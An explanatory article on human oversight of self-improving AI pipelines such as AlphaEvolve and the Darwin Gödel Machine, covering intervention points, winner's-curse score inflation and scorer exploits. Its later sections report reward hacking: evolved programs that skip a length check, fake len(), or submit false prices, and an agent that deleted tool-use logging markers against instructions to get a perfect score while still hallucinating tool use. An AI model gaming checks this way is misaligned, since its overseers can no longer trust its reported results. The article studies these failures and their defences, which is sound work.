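# Oversight of self-improving AI pipelines that score and adopt their own programs

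## How a self-improving pipeline works, and where people can intervene

A self-improving pipeline is an automated loop that proposes changes to programs or AI systems, scores them, keeps some, and builds its next round on those. The changes usually come from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text and code. Since 2023, researchers have used such loops to find mathematical constructions and faster algorithms, and more recently to improve AI coding tools and the software that companies use to train new models.

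A run can produce thousands of candidate programs. An automatic score sorts them, and no one reads most of them, but people remain responsible for the output. The literature on how people can understand, correct or stop the process is young, and much of it consists of preprints and companies' accounts of their own systems.

### The loop

The *generator* is the AI model or agent that writes the candidates. The *scorer* is whatever rates a candidate automatically: a test suite, a simulator, a benchmark or another AI model. Past candidates sit in the *archive*, from which the next parents come, and the *gate* is the rule or person that decides whether a scored change enters the working system. In outline:

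```
1  archive = [(first_program, scorer(first_program))]
2  repeat until the budget runs out or a person stops the run:
3      parent = choose(archive)
4      child  = generator(parent)
5      result = scorer(child)
6      if gate(child, result) accepts:
7          add (child, result) to archive
8  put the best program into use, if a second gate accepts it
```

In one example from *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the task is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The first program draws a poor graph. The generator rewrites part of that program. The scorer runs the new version, counts the edges in the resulting graph and subtracts a penalty for any triangle or four-cycle. If the new version passes the gate, it goes into the archive, where it can become the parent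 of later versions. The loop changes the program rather than the graph itself because many good graphs have short descriptions in code. A search among programs can therefore test far fewer candidates, which matters when each one requires a call to a language model.

The gate appears twice in the outline. At line 6 it controls which programs enter the archive. Within the search, the archive is the working system, since any program in it can shape later rounds. At line 8 the gate controls which programs are used outside the search, for instance on a company's servers. In the search systems described below, the gate at line 6 is a few lines of code, and any human review happens at line 8.

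Everything in the loop depends on line 5. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the intended task. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this, for example, when their scorers checked conditions such as positivity only approximately and the search found programs that exploited the approximation. A held-out test is used only to check the search's results, not to guide the search. A program that has merely adapted to the scorer's examples will tend to do worse on it.

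### Program search with a fixed scorer

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, was an early pipeline of this kind. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) presented its results as the first discoveries made with LLMs on open problems in the mathematical sciences. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues published the full account, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, in *Nature*. FunSearch changed a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and it used millions of model outputs.

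AlphaEvolve, its successor, changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of model outputs. The user must supply a first program, which has to be complete but can be very crude, and a function called `evaluate`, which takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). In the source file, the user puts marker comments around the blocks of code that may change, and everything outside the markers stays fixed. In the paper's example, a script that trains an image classifier, the neural network's definition is inside the markers and `evaluate` is outside them.

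In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and a few other past programs from the archive and puts them, with their scores, into a long prompt. The language model responds with search-and-replace edits, each giving a passage to find in the parent and the text to replace it with. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

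Scoring can run in stages, with small tests first to remove weak candidates before an evaluation that can take on the order of 100 compute-hours. The archive's rules preserve variety as well as quality, because a search that keeps only the current highest-scoring programs tends to get stuck. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns code for computing on encrypted data, describes the gate at line 6 from the user's side. The system ranks the scored programs and returns only correct ones near the top to the archive.

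The search can change the marked code, but the scorer, the skeleton, the language models and the archive's rules stay as people set them. Users can partly relax this with two options. The first adds separate LLM calls that grade qualities hard to express as a formula, such as a program's simplicity, so part of the score comes from a learned judge (a scorer that is itself an AI model). The second lets the LLM write instructions for its own prompt. These evolve in their own archive alongside the programs, so the generator's instructions change during the run without anyone editing them. Neither option lets the search rewrite `evaluate`.

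Google's own applications differ mostly in how engineers handled line 8. In one application, AlphaEvolve found a program that ranks the data-centre machines on which a waiting job could run. Google's scheduler, Borg, first excludes machines that lack the capacity, so a bad ranking could waste resources but not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Engineers scored the candidates in a simulator fed with past workloads, then measured the winner on recent workloads not used in the search before installing it across the fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

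Chip designers checked the change to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. For a piece of the code that runs transformer models, the pipeline compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The experts' check was much stronger than a score alone could be, and it was feasible because there was one final program to read.

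In another application, the loop's output feeds back into the generator. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule by which a training program for Gemini splits large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. The affected code ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Because Gemini is also the model inside AlphaEvolve, the pipeline had shortened the training of its own successor. The gain is small, and the figures are Google DeepMind's own, but such uses are now routine. According to the company's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, AlphaEvolve has moved from pilot tests to regular use in designing the next generation of chips.

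### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people want. The idea of a program that improves *itself* is older, and its strictest form is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The gate in this machine is a mathematical proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the machine as an algorithm that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

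Nobody can supply proofs of this kind for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. The tool ought to help, but whether it does depends on how the model was trained and on the rest of the set-up, and a tool tuned for one agent may confuse another. The paper's system, also called the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore tries each change on a benchmark. This gives overseers evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, whereas a proof would cover every case within its assumptions. The method also relies on the paper's stated assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving its own code.

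The system evolves a coding agent, which is Python code that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit programs. The first agent has two tools, a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the system picks a parent agent. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one new feature. The parent then adds that feature to a copy of its own code. The system tests the resulting child on 10 benchmark tasks, then on 50 more if it passes, and tests the strongest candidates on a total of 200.

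A child can enter the archive even with a low score, as long as its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. A child that can't edit code could never modify itself again. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, only 51.3% of the children could still edit code.

Selection at line 3 uses the score. For agent *i*, let α be the fraction of benchmark tasks it solves and *n* the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

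w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours neglected ones. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children weighs 0.5. After four working children it weighs 0.1. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks and has no children weighs about 0.05, so it still gets an occasional turn. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out.

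Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so the system could not get better at improving itself, and the score reached 39.0%. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and the score reached 23.0%. The archive, which the system cannot modify, therefore appears to have contributed more than the self-editing, though the gaps may partly be noise. One full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, and the three repeat runs to check stability used a cheaper benchmark, Polyglot.

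The agent may change its tools, its prompts and its way of working. In one adopted change, the agent attempts a task several times and another model picks the best attempt, so the generator now includes an evaluation step. The language models' weights and the benchmark stay fixed, and the system cannot modify archive upkeep or parent selection. As future work, Zhang and colleagues mention letting the system modify these last two processes and letting agents rewrite the training scripts for the underlying model.

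The prompt for o1 contains the benchmark's private tests, which the agent does not see during evaluation, so answers could in principle leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the changes by hand and found no sign of this. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

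### Research inside an AI company

A company that develops AI models runs a much looser version of the loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages. Researchers first propose and rank ideas. They then design experiments, which means writing code and collecting or generating data. Next, they run the experiments, sometimes on many machines at once, and watch for failures. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI systems can take over part of any stage, such as suggesting a hypothesis, or, at the extreme, carry out the whole sequence as a team of artificial researchers.

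Almost everything in a self-improving pipeline may change, including the training code, the data, the evaluations, and the weights of the model that later serves as the generator. No marker comments separate the scorer from what it scores. Any part that stays fixed does so because people restrict changes to it through permissions, budgets and review, and they can relax any of these under deadline pressure.

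People have most clearly kept the choice of research direction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites an essay in which the AI company Anthropic says that its AI model writes most of the company's new code, while people still decide which problems matter.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by who checks the improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, the signal for improvement is automatic, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. Nearly all the surveyed papers fall into the second group. Closed loops are rare, and Chen and colleagues consider those that also rewrite their own scorer the most consequential. The survey covers published research,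 and outsiders know about practice inside the leading companies only from what those companies choose to release.

### Where people can act

Chan and colleagues say that an actor has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to produce the outputs they want. Having a person somewhere in the pipeline is therefore not enough. An engineer who can halt a run but cannot tell what it is doing meets only half of the definition, as does a researcher who reads every log but has no say in the process. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". A company can hire reviewers and buy monitoring tools and still leave this gap open if it skips the oversight work to save time or money.

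In terms of the outline above, people can act at these points:

- setting the task, before line 1
- writing the scorer that line 5 calls
- limiting what the generator may edit at line 4
- approving a change, at line 6 or line 8
- watching the run
- stopping it, at line 2
- undoing a change, from the record in the archive

Small choices in the task description can have large effects. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a certain kind of small point set in a grid of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When they added to the prompt that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more for large q, it soon found sets that left out that order of points. They report that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve,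 describes specialists who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the search towards valid solutions. These accounts can both be true if it takes hours to write a first version of the task and months to discover its missing constraints.

People use the scorer to state what they want, and the obvious way to state it is often a poor one. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the cylinders that touched. This gave the search credit for near misses, and it succeeded faster. A person who understands the scorer can predict a good deal about what the loop will produce, including some of the ways it may go wrong.

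Limits on what a pipeline can edit work without anyone watching the run, but they protect only what their designers thought to include. The markers in AlphaEvolve are one example. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with strict time limits and restricted network access. They also suggest that future systems might include a part that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agent cannot modify.

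Approval can come from a threshold in code, as at line 6 in both search systems, or from an expert's judgement, as with Google's chip circuit. An expert's approval counts as oversight, as Chan and colleagues define it, only if the expert understands the change. One short final program is easier to understand than a long series of edits.

While a pipeline runs, people can follow its scores and read its changes. Zhang and colleagues did both, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* presents an interface for setting up and monitoring AlphaEvolve experiments. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, required more of its user, who had to interpret the results and throw out rules that led nowhere. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the program had no reliable scorer of its own. The user made up for that, which was workable at the pace of a single program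 in 1983.

Stopping a search does comparatively little harm, because the archive already holds everything of value the search has found. AlphaEvolve works on many candidates at the same time, so a sudden stop would lose those still under evaluation, but little else.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a change proves bad. Schmidhuber's method from the 1990s backtracked through a system's self-modifications and cancelled those that had not led to a lasting acceleration in reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a complete lineage of its code changes and test results, so people can trace a fault to the round that introduced it and return to the version before. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the code and prompts around a model are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than updates to the model itself. If a company's engineers have already used the bad version to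 write other software or train the next model, restoring the earlier version does not change that software or model.

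## Why the best score overstates the real improvement

A self-improving pipeline keeps the candidates with the highest scores. Part of any score is luck, because a candidate may happen to suit the tasks in the test or give unusually good answers on one run. Choosing the highest score therefore selects for luck as well as quality, and the winner usually does worse when retested. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs even when the scorer works correctly and no candidate exploits it.

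### The best of 100 equal candidates

Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates that are all equally good, each with a true pass rate of 50%. The scorer tests each one on 200 tasks, and all the results are independent. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one candidate's score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the best candidate shows a score of about 59%. On 200 fresh tasks its expected score is 50%, the same as everyone else's. The log of the run would show a gain of nine points where there was none.

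The overstatement grows slowly as more candidates are tested. The best of 4 scores about 54%, and the best of 1,000 about 61%. Testing each candidate on more tasks reduces the overstatement, but also slowly. With 800 tasks per candidate instead of 200, the best of 100 still scores about 54%.

Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but by less than its score suggests. Let *m* be the candidates' average true pass rate, *s* the standard deviation of their true pass rates, and *e* the standard error of a score. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the expected true pass rate behind an observed score *x* is

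m + h² (x − m), where h² = s² / (s² + e²)

The factor h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. The correction is known as shrinkage, because it pulls each score back towards the average. In the example above, with 100 candidates, 200 tasks and an average of 50%, it gives these results:

| Spread of true quality (s) | h² | Best score on average | Winner's expected true pass rate |
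|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 59% | 50% |
| 2 points | 0.24 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 points | 0.67 | 65% | 60% |
| 10 points | 0.89 | 77% | 74% |

A search whose candidates are slight rewrites of one another belongs near the top of the table, where a high score is the weakest evidence of real improvement. People who run a pipeline don't know *s* in advance, but they can estimate *s*² by subtracting *e*² from the variance of the observed scores.

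### Noise, overfitting and the wrong measure

Three different errors can separate a score from real quality, and they need different checks.

*Run-to-run noise* makes the same program score differently on the same tasks, because language models give varying answers and test environments sometimes fail. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), a paper on the code and prompts around a model, reports that the score from a single evaluation can swing by several points on borderline tasks, and that a timeout in the checking program can look like a change in quality. Scoring the same program again exposes this kind of error.

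*Overfitting* means that a program is better suited to the tasks used in the search than to other tasks of the same kind. If every candidate in the example gave identical answers on every run, the winner would score 59% on the same 200 tasks each time, so repeating them wouldn't reveal that it averages only 50% on new ones. Overfitting gets worse if the generator receives a list of the tasks a program failed and writes patches for those tasks alone.

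A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* describes an automated audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. The audit identified problems in the benchmark for all 74 tasks, and problems in the agent for only 35. It covered only frequently failed tasks, so it gives no defect rate for the whole benchmark. But on tasks like these, an agent that learns from its low score may be adapting to a faulty test. More runs or more tasks from the same source would not help, so someone has to check whether the score measures success at the intended task.

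### How large the overstatement is in practice

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model is given the current instruction and four tasks it failed, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on a fixed set of tasks and adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current one. The tasks include sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang held out 600 examples of each kind of task.

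In a preregistered study, the final instruction's score in the loop was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy when the loop used 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256. Held-out gains grew with the number of tasks in the question-sorting benchmark but not in the mathematics one, so a larger test can make the reported gain more accurate without making the real gain larger.

One reason for the large excess is that good proposals were rare. In exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. A gate that accepts any positive difference will also accept some harmful changes that happened to score well. With 16 tasks, the winner's true lead over the average version in its round was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

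Hu and Tang adapted the shrinkage formula to this setting. All four versions are scored on the same tasks and compared with the same current instruction, so they share some error that can't make one version beat another. Their *e* therefore counts only the error that differs between versions. In one test with 16 tasks, the winners' average lead was 5.0 points off the held-out average without the correction and within 0.6 points with it. The estimate of h² from any single run was imprecise, so the correction is more reliable on average over many decisions than for one change.

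Most loops reuse the same tasks in every round, which lets the luck accumulate. With 16 tasks, scores overstated the gains from changes accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average. After 11 to 20 rounds, the overstatement reached 13.6 points. With 256 tasks, it was 0.1 points in the first round and 1.7 points after 11 to 20 rounds.

Reuse may also block real improvements. Once the loop has adopted a lucky instruction, later versions have to beat its inflated score, so a better version with ordinary luck may fail. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it but do not isolate it as a cause. In one setting with three runs, the final gain did not rise when they drew new tasks every round.

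These experiments used small models and short instructions, so the exact size of the overstatement may not carry over to large code searches. Besides their own loops, Hu and Tang also tested two existing tools for improving prompts. With 16 validation tasks, they found overstatements of up to 26 points in GEPA and 7 points in MIPROv2.

### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind researchers met the same difficulty in a larger search. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, the attention probe, and the search generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Each design's score was its weighted error rate on validation data, which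 is separate from the data used to train the probes.

Training a probe starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so the same design can perform better or worse depending on the seed. Kramár and colleagues believe the sharp drop in error early in the search came from "climbing randomness", as some seeds happened to do well on the chosen measure. They reduced this noise by having the scorer train each design with several seeds. They also simulated a simplified search with made-up improvements and measurement noise to help decide whether to use more computing power to reduce the noise.

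The improvement on test data was smaller than the researchers had expected from the search curve. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect probe. In the paper's main comparison, which weights the errors differently, the test error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53% for the evolved design. The improvement is probably real, since the evolved design had the lower test error in more than 96% of statistical resamples.

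Noise may not explain the whole shortfall, because the search and the main comparison used different weightings. The test was also not fully independent, because the validation data in the search included some long prompts, a type of data that the main comparison reserved for testing. Most of the gain came from such prompts, where the attention probe missed 88% of attacks and the evolved probe missed 5%. To check for contamination, Kramár and colleagues tried the evolved design on other classification tasks with a different model. It performed well, but only about as well as the attention probe.

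The search's score also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. The evolved probe missed 11% of a set of known jailbreaks, while the original missed 2%. A program can get worse at anything the score omits, even as its score rises.

For the main comparison, Kramár and colleagues trained each of ten designs with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this reduced test error by 0.8 points on average, but by no more than about 0.3 points in half the designs, and in one design it slightly increased test error. The seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they picked, but it was the best of 100 on the test data, so part of its lead must also be luck.

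### Whether a good agent has good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches over self-editing agents, also uses their scores to choose parents for new agents, assuming that agents that code better produce better successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's current score is a poor predictor of how good its successors will be. A high-scoring agent may have descendants that stop improving, while the benefit of a change that makes an agent better at editing code may appear only several generations later.

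Their measure considers an agent's clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. The agent's *clade-metaproductivity* is the expected performance of the best agent in that clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over every agent a′ in the final clade of a

Here U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. No one can know this value during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the clade's pooled pass rate, which is the number of tests all its members have passed so far divided by the number they have taken. For example, suppose agent A passes 10 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 30 of 80, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 52 of 80. A scores higher than B individually, but the pooled rate is 40% for A's clade and 60% for B's. The system then randomly draws a plausible pass rate for each clade, with less spread for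 clades that have more results, and the agent whose clade has the highest draw becomes the next parent.

Wang and colleagues compared such predictions with the best score that each agent's descendants actually reached. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant from the pooled estimate. They also ran the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that uses benchmark scores as its guide. The correlations below give more weight to predictions based on more tests:

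| Prediction | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Without that weighting, the new method's advantage on the SWE-bench tasks is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41. Some of the apparent mismatch may also be noise. Random error in an agent's score weakens its correlation with anything else, even if true skill predicts good descendants perfectly. Pooling many tests reduces that error. The best descendant's score is also the highest of several noisy scores. Either way, one agent's measured score is weak evidence of how well its descendants will perform.

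The Huxley-Gödel Machine started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks and reached 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through, reached 50.0%. The top two scores differ by two tasks, or about 3 points, and the standard error of a single score on 60 tasks is about 6 points. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage in computing time is clearer, since it used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

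A longer run gives better evidence that the agents improved. In a run of 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on the 207 tasks of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, while the starting agent solved 34.8%. The gain was therefore 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search and 5.3 points on the new ones. Much of the improvement carried over, though the difference between the two gains is not an exact measure of overfitting because the benchmarks differ.

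### Scoring edits before they run

Testing every proposed edit takes a lot of compute, so in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict which edits were worth testing. Their agent is a prompt and a short loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. Before each search, they tested 96 edits four times each on 16 tasks. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts an edit's result from its parent's pass rate and eight numbers computed from the edit's text. At each of the next 24 steps, the generator proposed eight edits and the pipeline ran only the one with the highest predicted score.

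The predictions were weak. When Darzi and colleagues checked them on edits left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured results was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. If the edits' quality follows a bell curve, choosing the top-ranked edit at that correlation gains roughly a fifth to a third of what a perfect ranking would gain. Because the measured results were noisy, the correlation with true quality may be somewhat higher. Still, the pipeline never runs seven of the eight edits, so it misses any good edit that the formula ranks low.

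Weak predictions can still help a search that makes many choices. The final agents' average scores on held-out tasks, over twelve runs each, were:

| Method | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 57.4% |
| Parent's pass rate only | 84.2% | 85.3% | 23.0% | 60.4% |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 85.1% | 86.5% | 25.7% | 64.0% |
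| Prediction from the edit and its parent | 87.0% | 86.6% | 28.4% | 65.2% |

The new method has the highest average in every column, but the evidence for a real advantage is uneven. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, it scored 2.8 points higher than selection by the parent's pass rate (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). It scored 1.9 points higher than Huxley-Gödel selection, but that interval includes zero (−0.9 to 4.7), so the two may be equally good.

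The prediction also required testing 96 edits, which used 6,144 of the 8,496 evaluations in each HumanEval+ run, or about 72%. Huxley-Gödel selection used the same total number of evaluations but ran 176 new agents, compared with 24 for the prediction method. The formula stayed fixed during the search, so it could become less accurate as the agents became less like the ones it was fitted on.

A small first test carries a similar risk. On the Darwin Gödel Machine's first 10 tasks, the measured score of an agent with a true pass rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A test this small can remove agents that fail almost everything, but it can't separate two that are nearly equal.

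### What the remedies cost

Repeated runs reduce run-to-run noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. A pipeline can limit the number of extra runs by retesting only its finalists. In the best-of-100 example, the first round takes 20,000 task runs, and testing the top five candidates on 200 fresh tasks each adds only 1,000. If the pipeline then picks the highest of the five new scores, that score is still biased upward, though by less than in the first round. If the five candidates were equally good, the best score would be about 54%.

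A pipeline can select agents more cautiously without running extra tests. When a search ends, Wang and colleagues compare agents at a low percentile of each one's plausible range of scores, rather than by average, and choose the highest. Suppose one agent has passed 9 of 10 tests and another 80 of 100. At the 5th percentile, their plausible pass rates are about 64% and 73%, so the second agent is chosen despite its lower average. The drawback is that an excellent new agent with few results can lose to an older, weaker one.

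Fresh held-out tasks correct for both noise and overfitting. Hu and Tang found that testing the starting and current instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, which is larger than many of the improvements in this field. Cutting that error to 3 points would take about 256 tasks. Holding tasks out also leaves fewer for the rest of the work. Darzi and colleagues divided the 164 HumanEval+ problems into 16 for fitting their formula, 48 for guiding the search and 100 for the final test.

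A held-out test also loses its value if people keep using its results to choose between programs. Suppose a team runs ten searches that all end in programs with a true pass rate of 50%, tests them on the same 200 held-out tasks, and publishes the best score. That score will average about 55%. A team can avoid this by limiting how often anyone consults the test, or by reserving a final set of tasks for a single use, but it then gets less feedback while it works. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a short AlphaEvolve run, finding out why held-out results lag behind the score, and fixing the scorer before a longer run. Each such round uses the held-out data for development, so the final figure needs to come from tasks that weren't used in any round.

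## Programs that exploit the scorer, and defences against them

Retests that expose a lucky score do not expose an exploit, because the program earns its score from something the scorer fails to check, and more runs give the same false result. Exploits therefore require different defences from those used against noise and overfitting.

### How a search finds and spreads exploits

A scorer measures only some of the consequences of doing the task its author has in mind. For example, someone who wants a fast schedule for 300 jobs might measure when the last job finishes. A schedule that contains only three jobs finishes much sooner. An engineer who knows what the schedule is for wouldn't submit it, but a search keeps whatever scores highest. A careless edit can create such an exploit without anyone intending it.

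Long searches make rare accidents likely. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit and that candidates are independent. The chance of at least one exploit among *N* candidates is

1 − 0.999^N

which is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99% for 5,000.

Selection then spreads the exploit through the archive. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists the settings for two search systems. The archive is divided into five groups, called islands, of at most five programs each. In 70% of rounds, the parent comes from the top 20% by score. In a full island, the top 20% is a single program, so if that program contained an exploit, it would be the parent in about 70% of the island's rounds. Its children would keep the exploit unless an edit removed it. After every 50 candidates, the system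 copies top programs to neighbouring islands. One of the two systems also includes the three highest-scoring programs in each prompt, so the generator can copy the exploit into programs that descend from other parents.

### A missing length check

A language model's key-value cache stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. For a long prompt, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' entries to delete. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each candidate policy rated the tokens and returned the positions of the *k* tokens to keep. The scorer then ran a language model with the reduced cache on RULER, a set of tests that mostly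 involve retrieving information from long texts.

Two of the searches produced policies that scored 95.6 when asked to delete 88% of the cache. The same model scored 95.7 with its full cache. Poudel and colleagues found the tiny loss suspicious, inspected the tokens that the policies kept, and discovered that they kept all of them. The generator had changed the first of these lines into the second:

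```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The function `argpartition` reorders the full list of positions so that the *k* best come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those *k*. Without `[-k:]`, the program returns every position. The scorer checked the language model's answers but not the number of tokens kept, so a policy that deleted nothing looked almost perfect. With `[-k:]` restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. An existing policy designed by hand scored 70.6, so neither search had improved on it.

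The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 rounds, which took about three weeks. By round 1,073 the search had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7. At round 1,264, a program without the cut scored 95.6 and became the new best, and the search did not keep the genuine policy. This time the cut was in a function that the researchers had placed outside the editable part of the file, but OpenEvolve did not enforce that boundary. The scorer in this run did not check the length either.

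### Programs that supply their own evidence

In other cases the scorer looked at the right quantity but relied on the program to report it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians from outside Google DeepMind who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them described a program that created its own type of list and changed the meaning of its length. Python makes this easy, as in this illustration:

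```
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

A language model wrote a `LongList` class for which `len()` returns one million even when the list is empty. This exploit did not require editing the evaluation function, because a scorer that calls `len()` on an object from the program gets whatever value the model wrote into the program. The case comes from a user's account, and the study does not record what first made the user suspicious.

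The network simulator used in the Cloudcast task had a similar weakness. The task is to plan how to copy data from one cloud location to several others at the lowest transfer cost. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulator took the price of each network link from the submitted plan instead of the real network. A program could deliver all the data correctly but state false prices, and the simulator would then calculate a fraction of the true cost. Running the program again produced exactly the same false cost. Oved and colleagues detected the false prices only when they compared the plan's links with those in the network the task supplied.

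The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a case that Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop agents from hallucinating tool use, such as claiming to have run tests that they never ran. The scorer recognised tool use from special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log. Agents could not reach the scoring function, but they could change the code that wrote the markers. One agent removed that code, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, and got a perfect score because the scorer had nothing left to detect. The hallucinations remained. Zhang and colleagues found the cause by reading the agent's changes.

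### An audit of 600 runs

Individual cases don't show how common exploits are or how much they distort published results. In October 2026, Oved and colleagues at IBM Research reported some figures from an audit of 600 logged searches. They had used three systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the generator. Each system ran 40 separate searches of 200 rounds on each task. As a baseline without evolution, they also had the model write 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

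Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The table shows the audit results for the best program of each run. The Cloudcast figures cover only 113 runs because seven of the winning programs would not run again.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
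| Cloudcast | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
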